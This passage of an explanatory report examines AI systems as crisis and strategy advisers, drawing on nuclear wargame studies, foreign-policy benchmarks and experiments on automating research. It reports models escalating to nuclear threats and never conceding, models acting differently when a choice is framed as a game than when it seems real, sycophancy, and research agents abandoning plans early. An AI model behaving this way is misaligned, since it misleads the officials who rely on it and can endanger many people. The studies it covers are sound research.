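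Next, the AI system would propose options. If officials presented a choice between retaliating and waiting, it could add others, such as switching the grid to manual control and using the incident channel to demand that the rival shut down the company's data center by midnight. It would estimate how long each option would take and whether it would be reversible.

It would then predict the rival's reply to each option. These are conditional forecasts, which AI systems may handle less well than ordinary ones.

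The adviser would also argue against whatever the leader favors. If the leader wanted to retaliate, the adviser would make the best case that the agents had acted without orders. Arguing the other side could be its most valuable task. Alnajar, reviewing a book on AI and geopolitics, quotes the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider's conclusion that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". An angry or overconfident leader needs to hear objections, and a sycophantic model would be bad at raising them.

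### RAND's strategist experiments

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) of the research institute RAND explores what he calls a radical future, in which AI models guide each country's strategy and mostly play against other models. He gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had the models react to one another's moves, and then had them discuss the lessons. He concludes that models guiding national strategy would trade dozens of moves a day as they probed for advantage, and that they could spiral toward conflict even if they were aware of the risk of escalation.

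He calls this "admittedly anecdotal evidence" because it comes from a small number of queries and scenarios. The set-up may also partly explain the fast pace, since the models responded to each other without waiting for a cabinet to approve each move. Models could also recognize the danger of escalation and escalate anyway, which is more worrying in an adviser than the fast pace. A larger experiment found the same thing.

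### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, across seven scenarios, including a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a threat to a regime's survival.

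In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

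In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or more on this scale, which Payne reports as tactical nuclear use. But that count includes threats to destroy cities, rated 850 and 950, so some of those games may not have involved a nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action they took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

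Models that escalated were often doing what the game rewarded. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side could even win by launching an all-out nuclear war, because the game treated this as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. The instructions also encouraged escalation, for example by warning the models in one scenario that failure to strike first "means certain destruction".

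The rules don't explain why the models behaved so differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
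|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Predictions within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, its highest action in each game had a median of 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. A government that tested an AI adviser only on problems without deadlines could therefore misjudge how the adviser would behave in a crisis.

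Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that had them, some of which also threatened the country's survival. The race for minerals is a partial check because it had a deadline but no such threat. GPT-5.2 still peaked between 450 and 725 there, compared with 125 to 450 in the scenarios without deadlines. That suggests the deadline mattered, but GPT-5.2 played that scenario only twice against other models.

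Accidents also affected the outcomes, and they occurred in 86% of games. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than intended, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was accidental. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. In one case, it had ordered what it called a "controlled" set of strikes, "strictly limited" to military targets. An adviser that judged each step separately could rate every step low-risk and still lead a government into an unintended war.

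### Predicting the other side

The predictions are the part of Payne's study most relevant to advising, because an adviser would also have to predict what opponents will do. Claude's predictions were the most accurate, and GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed.

The accuracy figures depend heavily on Payne's scale. Limited sanctions rate 20 and artillery exchanges rate 60, so a model that predicted sanctions when the actual move was an artillery exchange would still fall within the 50-point margin. Higher up the scale, neighboring actions can be 150 points apart, so a prediction only one step off could count as a miss. The measure is too lenient in the early stages of a crisis, when a leader has the most room to change course.

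Large underestimates are rare in any one turn, but they add up. If a model has a probability $u$ of badly underestimating its opponent each turn, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-u)^n$$

Games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average. If errors were independent, Claude's 6% error rate would give a 46% chance of at least one bad underestimate over ten turns, and GPT-5.2's 11% would give 69%. The errors probably cluster, though, because a model that misreads its opponent once is likely to do so again. Clustering would make a crisis with no such error more likely, but it would also mean several errors in a row when they did occur.

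On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to winning and thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a warning. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. Claude had also written that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. A leader who saw only the prediction would have missed this risk, so an adviser should report its doubts along with its best guess.

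These predictions were about other AI models. Models trained on similar text may find one another easier to predict than they would find a foreign leader, or they may overlook the same things. Payne's study had no human players, so we can't tell from the results whether a human adviser would have done better.

### Why models escalate

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study, found that older models acting on their own also escalated, even in neutral scenarios, and in patterns the researchers could not reliably predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 were the most cautious, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the most aggressive. Payne also summarizes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. Developers have since replaced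 all these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the training data explains much of this behavior. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn from the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it by changing the training data.

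Some critics of Payne's results object mainly that games between AI models provide evidence about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. That is a good reason not to use the results to predict a real war. The objection matters less when a government is deciding whether to use one of these models as an adviser, because it then needs to know about the model's own tendencies.

### Asking for a recommendation

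*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing advice by asking models what a country should do. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. The researchers swapped different countries into the scenarios where this made sense and put the resulting 66,473 questions to seven models from 2024.

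Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models tested had some biases about particular countries, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers. A cautious recommendation isn't necessarily a good one, because giving way can encourage an aggressor. The country biases are easier to interpret, since they show that a model could give two rivals different advice about the same situation. Some differences are reasonable, because countries have different allies and weapons, but a leader would want to know whether the advice depended on those facts or only on the country's name. To check this, an adviser could answer the question again with the names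 removed.

The language of the request can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 study whose full title includes the advice to ask in Japanese, tested nine models on the same crisis in different languages. Two countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one has nuclear weapons. By the tenth round, the model can launch them and win with no risk of retaliation. The earlier rounds are the same for every model, so any difference between languages in the final choice comes from the language itself.

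Several of these models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. This is a problem for anyone choosing an adviser, because a model that does well in a wargame might refuse to help in a real emergency, or change its advice once it had reason to think the emergency was real.

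*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests framing more systematically than Payne's scenarios, which changed many framing details at once. Its escalation scenarios vary whether the prompt describes a threat as existential and whether it says an option involves a tactical or a strategic nuclear strike. A government could test its own adviser the same way, by rewording a briefing without changing the facts and checking whether the recommendation changes.

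### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a leader has to choose one action, while an adviser can present several and leave the choice to a person. Some of the models' failures could therefore be less serious in an adviser. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened to destroy cities in the same turn. An adviser that wrote the same sentence would have done part of its job, provided the leader read it.

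The change of role could also hide a bias. The models in Payne's games never made a concession. If an adviser had the same tendency, it might leave concessions off its list of options, and the leader might not notice the omission. A simple precaution would be to require every list to include at least one option that reduces the conflict, along with the best argument for it. Panda and Reddie recommend a similar supporting role for AI in wargames, where it could help human players think through an adversary's likely responses.

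Research on company leaders has the same limitation. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a simulation of a battery manufacturer that required balancing short-term profits against investment in new technology. The models ran the simulated company themselves, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how well they would advise the leader of a real one.

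### People deciding with AI advice

The most useful experiment would compare people who had AI advice in a crisis with people who didn't. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a much simpler decision. Its 572 participants included people who had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and a control group decided alone. Participants preferred the AI advice, but neither the AI nor the human advice changed how people split the money.

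Advice might have a larger effect in a crisis than in the charity experiment. How much to give to charity depends mostly on a person's own values, while a leader facing an attack needs facts and predictions that an adviser could supply. But the experiment shows that people can like advice without acting on it, so a leader's satisfaction with an AI adviser would be a poor measure of its usefulness.

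*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias (relying too heavily on a machine's recommendations) and had better-calibrated views of AI. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce this bias. That is encouraging for military staff, but the leader they report to may have had neither kind of training.

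A crisis study could borrow features from other experiments. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants command forces in a strategy game with about 30 seconds for each decision, while one AI system advises on defense and another on offense. The study examines how people assign blame between the AI advisers when the results of a decision arrive late, as they often would in a real crisis.

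In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. The difference between the forecasts shows how much the advice influenced participants. In one part, they can get extra AI advice only by entering a code before time runs out. A similar test could show whether busy leaders would consult an AI adviser at all.

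RAND already runs exercises that could be used to test AI advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants act as the US president's most senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. The organizers could give an AI adviser to half the groups, chosen at random, and have experts grade the decisions without knowing which groups had one.

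Four runs would be too few. Suppose both groups without the adviser chose to escalate and both groups with it didn't. Even if the adviser had no effect, random assignment would produce this split one time in six. With eight groups, the equivalent split would happen by chance one time in 70, but the organizers would need twice as many participants. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that human wargames would need an impractically large number of runs to account for differences in players' backgrounds and states of mind, and recommends AI players instead. AI players could help test the scenario, but measuring how an adviser affects human decisions requires human players.

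## Why strategy questions resist automation

Experts could grade decisions in a crisis exercise within days, but strategy research deals with broader questions, such as whether a country should let several companies compete to build advanced AI or merge their work into one national project. A single project might end the race between the companies, leave more time for safety work and make it easier to keep spies out, but it might also give whoever ran it more power than any institution could check. An AI system can write a fluent memo for either side in minutes, but nobody has a good way to tell which memo is right.

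### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. He includes mathematics here because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to rely on, so they can only think about the work and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. The question of whether to centralize AI development has parts of each kind:

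| Kind of research | How people judge an answer | Part of the centralization question |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Measure it | How much faster could one project train a model with all the companies' chips? |
| Normal science | Test it against data | Have large research organizations lost more secrets to spies than small ones? |
| Conceptual | Weigh the arguments | Is a slower, more careful transition worth the risk that one group gains lasting power? |

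These categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how hard it is to produce. Relativity required a huge conceptual leap, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

A reliable score matters for automation because developers can train a model on it, as Cotra noted about code. They can also use it to choose the best models and instructions. For conceptual research, the score would have to come from people's opinions, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of settling conceptual questions. AI could soon do the measurable parts of the centralization question very well, but the answer would probably depend mainly on the conceptual parts.

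### The same model on two kinds of task

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 show how much a reliable score helps. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and following instructions planted in a document. Five agents worked on each behavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then study the other agents' results and try again.

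Each behavior had three to five public tests, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap, so $c = 0.5$. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting a difficult test.

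The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, and the improvement held on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the behaviors, and the agents beat the best human idea for each after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

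Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, computing power for experiments, and $3,000 worth of model use. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work.

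The agents did all the engineering, except that the team had to fix one bug in the surrounding software. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five. The agent working on tables tried a handful of signals from inside the model, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its budget in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

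The experiments are hard to compare directly because Chen's agents had to beat a single untested idea, while Kirgis's had to match months of work by specialists. Two papers are also a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and some of the core team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the same model did both kinds of work, so a lack of general ability can't explain the whole difference. Chen's agents received a trustworthy score after every attempt and could drop whatever wasn't working, whereas Kirgis's had to judge for themselves whether an approach was worth continuing, and they judged badly. An AI system working on the centralization question would have to make the same kind of judgment with far fewer experiments to help it.

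### No quick test of a right answer

A government that merged its AI companies might wait years to learn how the merger turned out and, as with any policy, would never learn what would have happened without it. Testing an adviser on past decisions is quicker, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that most of the outcomes are already in models' training data, a problem that also affects tests of forecasters. Simulations avoid this problem, but their designers decide in advance which choices succeed. If the designers assumed that mergers prevent accidents, an adviser would score well for recommending one.

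Expert opinion may not be a good enough substitute for a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that on some tasks people have no clear criteria for success and their judgment is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A model trained to win their approval would have learned to give the same wrong answer. Experiments eventually proved the physicists wrong, but a government can't experiment with centralization before it has to decide whether to centralize.

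More analysis doesn't necessarily help, because many reports can share one mistake. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a single project would be safer or more dangerous, then receives three AI-written reports that conclude it would be safer. Each report is four times as likely to reach that conclusion if it is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds that a single project would be safer rise to $4^3 = 64$ to 1, or about 98%. If all three depend entirely on the same assumption about how spies operate, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of a model have the same training.

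Human strategists lack feedback too, so it would be unfair to demand that an AI adviser provide proof no human could. Carlsmith notes that developers only need to evaluate conceptual work well enough to get AI systems to match the best human researchers. That may be feasible, since philosophers often agree on which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusion. A government could therefore hope for memos on centralization as good as those of its best analysts, and many more of them. But the best analysts disagree with one another, so matching them wouldn't settle the question. People also usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to find the answer, but less evidence that an AI system is.

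Many people also hope that judging research will be easier than producing it. Kirgis's experiment gives this hope some support. An AI reviewer accepted none of the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The AI reviews also mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents gave its approval too much weight.

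An AI reviewer could probably catch an invented statistic or a missing counterargument in a memo on centralization, but two memos could pass every such check and still recommend opposite policies.

Carlsmith proposes experiments to test how much AI can improve human judgment. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help. They could also have AI systems argue for and against an answer that specialists already know, and see whether a non-specialist judge picks the right side. This is ordinary empirical research, so AI systems could do a lot of it, which is one reason he is fairly optimistic about eventually automating conceptual work. A method that passed these tests would still need to catch mistakes that no specialist had recognized, and planted errors can't show whether it would.

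### Business scholars on whether AI can do strategy

Business strategists have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects short essays from a panel debate that the journal *Strategy Science* helped organize in August 2025.

Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if scholars make strategy verifiable. He wants them to build prediction tests on unseen cases, such as how share prices respond to a company's announcements. He also wants experts to compare AI-written plans with human ones, and researchers to test abilities such as causal reasoning. He imagines systems that generate millions of options and score each one roughly, as chess programs do with moves, rather than a chief executive simply asking a chatbot what to do.

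Csaszar cites a 2024 experiment of his own in which experienced investors rated AI-written business plans above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a startup accelerator. The AI's plans were convincing, but nobody had put them into practice, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have made more money.

Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy because it recombines patterns from the past, while strategists have to reason about things that don't exist yet. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. The model would have called it wrong because most of the writers it learned from did. Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. Felin's example is a good warning against treating a model's summary of received opinion as a judgment. But it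 doesn't show that AI is worse than people, because many scholars of the time would have made the same mistake.

The centralization question is hard for both AI and human advisers because it has few close precedents, so they have to rely on analogies such as the Manhattan Project. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal's special issue, describes a study in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models. The models rarely missed a valid analogy to a business problem but often suggested false ones, while people missed many valid analogies but rarely misapplied one. A sensible division of labor would be for an AI system to list historical precedents for centralization and for people to discard the misleading ones.

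The introductory essay predicts that AI will enter strategy work through the tasks where its performance is easiest to measure, which may not be the tasks that involve the deepest reasoning. In the centralization debate, this could give officials rigorous estimates of how fast a merged project would train models but much weaker analysis of who would control the project. They might then give training speed too much weight just because the numbers looked more solid.

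### Choosing the question

The agents in Kirgis's experiment started with a question that specialists had already chosen, but strategists often have to find the question first. Asking "One project or several?" may frame the choice badly, because a government could also keep the companies separate but impose common security rules, or prepare a merger and carry it out only after a specified warning sign. An adviser that compared only the original two options, however carefully, could miss the best policy.

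Kirgis and colleagues write that language models are well known for failing to question the premise of a request. Claude Code made a similar mistake when it kept an outdated definition in Hall's study of postal voting.

The introductory essay in *Strategy Science* divides strategic reasoning into four levels: predicting a trend, estimating the effect of a familiar action, extrapolating to an unfamiliar action, and building a new model of how to reach some future state. It leaves people to frame the problem at every level. In research on centralization, for example, an AI system might predict how many chips each company will have next year (the first level), but people would have to decide whether chips are the right thing to predict.

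AI can suggest alternative framings with very little compute, so asking for them may be an easy fix for part of this problem. But more ideas don't guarantee better judgment. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that Kanis and colleagues found that people who used a language model took a broader but shallower view of a strategic problem, and that their foresight didn't improve.

In Chen's study, people had already decided which ten behaviors were failures and which tests would measure them. Agents that then started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, but this doesn't show that AI researchers need no human direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to aim at when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. Similarly, on the question of centralization, an official might tell agents to minimize the theft of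 AI models. The agents might find an excellent way to do that, but the official would already have made the most important strategic choice.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of what a strategist needs to know isn't written down. For example, someone who has merged rival organizations may have learned which disputes to settle before announcing the merger and which promises the staff won't believe.

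In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this kind of gap will keep automated AI research from quickly producing systems that are good at everything. AI systems get good at what they can practice, he says, and companies lack the data to let them practice most things. Programming is an exception because code is a record of the work. For most other jobs, the available text consists of descriptions and advice, and learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning wouldn't help where no record of the work exists.

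Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because AI researchers confined to a data center couldn't tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to the outside world. Even in programming, he says, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test.

He also suspects that some of the necessary facts don't exist until people act. For example, the success of a merged AI project would depend on whether the best researchers stayed or quit, and many might not know which they would do until they had to decide. A survey could give a rough idea, but people don't always do what they say they will.

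Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", and much of his evidence is analogies and anecdotes about board games. The main reason to doubt him is that skills may transfer from fields with good measurements to fields without them. Carlsmith considers this a possible route to automating conceptual work, and he already finds the leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. That is only mild evidence against Reed, because philosophers do much of their work in writing, which gives models plenty of examples to learn from, while merging two companies leaves a much less complete record.

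According to the introductory essay in *Strategy Science*, language models have improved impressively overall at strategic decisions in the business simulation that Allen and McDonald used, but the most advanced models have become worse at managing uncertainty. Progress on one part of strategy therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

Transfer could also come too late. Carlsmith warns that it might require much more powerful systems, which would be more dangerous to use. A government might have to decide whether to centralize before such systems exist. If Reed is right, AI advisers will become good at such decisions mainly by working on real ones. Governments would then have to start using AI advisers on smaller problems well before an intelligence explosion and keep working notes that developers could use for training.

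### Confidential facts

Other relevant facts exist in writing but are secret. Whether centralization is wise depends partly on how far ahead the leading company is, how well each company protects its models, and what intelligence agencies know about foreign projects. An AI system without this information would have to rely on companies' public statements. Better reasoning would help it spot contradictions in those statements, but wouldn't let it reliably reconstruct what they leave out.

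A government can solve this problem more easily than the lack of tacit knowledge, because it can give the AI system access to secret information. A moderately capable model on a classified network might give better advice on centralization than a much stronger one that had read only public documents. But companies may refuse to share secrets that could reach their rivals, and every additional system with access gives spies another target.

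Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check the advice. Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report had this effect. If a classified adviser recommended a single project, outside experts could examine its general argument but not the facts that might have decided the matter.

### Disagreements about values

Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about centralization, because they care about different things. Suppose the best available research, from humans and AI together, produced these estimates:

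| | One project | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people lose control of AI | 8% | 10% |
| Chance that a small group uses AI to seize power | 6% | 2% |

Let a seizure of power count as one unit of harm and a loss of control as $v$ units. If at most one of these disasters can happen, a single project has the lower expected harm when

$$8v + 6 < 10v + 2$$

which means when $v$ is greater than 2. Someone who considers the two disasters equally bad should prefer several companies. Someone who considers losing control three times as bad should prefer one project. More accurate probabilities could move the threshold, but they can't tell anyone what $v$ ought to be. Training a model on people's judgments wouldn't settle it either, because the answer would depend on whose judgments the developers used.

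AI labor could still help by finding better options. Suppose it designed safeguards that cut the chance of a seizure of power under a single project from 6% to 3%. The condition would become $8v + 3 < 10v + 2$, so a single project would be better for anyone whose $v$ is above 0.5. Both people in the example would then support it without changing their values. The safeguards wouldn't persuade someone who thinks no unelected group should hold so much power, however small the risk, because that objection isn't about expected harm.

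According to the introductory essay, James Evans, a sociologist on the *Strategy Science* panel, argues that AI will do strategy well only if it brings out productive disagreement within an organization. In the original example, an AI adviser could do this by reporting that the choice between projects depends on whether losing control is more than twice as bad as a seizure of power. If it only recommended one project, officials might mistake a value judgment for a research finding.

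## Human decision speed as the limit

Suppose an AI system could answer every factual question about centralizing AI development and explain which value judgments the choice depends on. Officials would still have to read the answers, consult the companies, bargain with other ministries and win a vote. AI can make the research many times faster without doing much to speed up these steps, so decisions may speed up far less than research does.

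### The steps that stay slow

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to any process in which some steps get faster and others don't. Engineers write Amdahl's law as

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}}$$

where $S$ is how many times faster the whole process becomes, $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the steps that speed up, and $k$ is how many times faster those steps become.

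A 100-day policy process might consist of 70 days of analysis and 30 days of consultation, bargaining and approval. If AI does the analysis 50 times faster, then $p = 0.7$ and $k = 50$. The analysis takes 1.4 days and the whole process takes 31.4, making it about 3.2 times faster. Even instant analysis would leave the 30 human days, so the overall speedup could not exceed about 3.3 times. At that point, cutting two days from the consultation would save more time than any further speedup of the analysis.

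If technology moved ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, a government would have to finish the process in 10 days to keep pace. With the same 50-fold speedup, AI would have to do about 92% of the original work, leaving people about 8 days instead of 30.

The calculation assumes that the human steps take as long as before. AI could shorten them, for example by summarizing responses to a consultation. It could also lengthen them, because every ministry, company and lobby group could produce more objections and counterproposals.

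### A queue of decisions

Amdahl's law describes one decision at a time, but an intelligence explosion would also increase the number of decisions. Suppose a cabinet committee can settle 4 proposals a month. It can keep up if 3 arrive each month, but if 30 arrive, its backlog grows by 26 a month. After a year, 312 proposals are waiting, and if the committee takes them in order, the newest will wait six and a half years.

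Delays grow even before the committee reaches its limit. In the simplest queue model with random arrivals and decision times, a proposal takes an average of $1/(\mu - \lambda)$ months from arrival to decision, where $\mu$ is the number of decisions the committee can make per month and $\lambda$ is the number of proposals that arrive per month. If the committee can make 4 decisions a month, an increase from 3 to 3.8 arrivals a month raises the average from one month to five.

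A real committee would deal with urgent proposals first, but someone would have to judge which ones were urgent. While the rest waited, companies would often do whatever they had already planned.

### How long laws and treaties take

Real decisions vary enormously in how long they take:

| Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 |
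| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Final talks took under two weeks in July 1963, and the treaty was in force by October |
| EU AI Act | Over three years from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Nine years of negotiation (1973 to 1982), then 12 more before it entered into force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Open for signature since 1996 and still not in force |

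AI can advance faster than legislators can write laws for it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the rest of the act.

Terms of office are fixed as well. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two years, the president serves four, and a British parliament can last five. If technology moved ten times faster, one presidential term would cover 40 years of change at the old rate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

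Some of this slowness is useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times faster, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. People may use some of the 30 human days to notice that their first idea was bad, though Amdahl's law treats those days only as delay.

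### Evidence from software companies

Software development is already an example of AI speeding up one step while people still do the next. Programmers usually submit a finished change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order. Based on comparisons between developers in the same months, the paper attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI.

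The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. People may also have reviewed less carefully, since the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review rather than by making human reviewers faster. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to approval.

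Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so any harm from the lost review may not have appeared yet.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at both coding and software releases among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that they didn't estimate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software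 themselves. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues use their results to estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which means the two are poor substitutes. To see what this implies, let $x$ be the output of an automated stage and $h$ the human effort that follows it. Set both to 1 at the start and, for simplicity, give them equal weight:

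$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling $x$ while $h$ stays the same raises final output $Y$ by 21%, and increasing $x$ without limit raises it by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, most of the benefit comes early. After that, large gains require more human capacity or less need for it.

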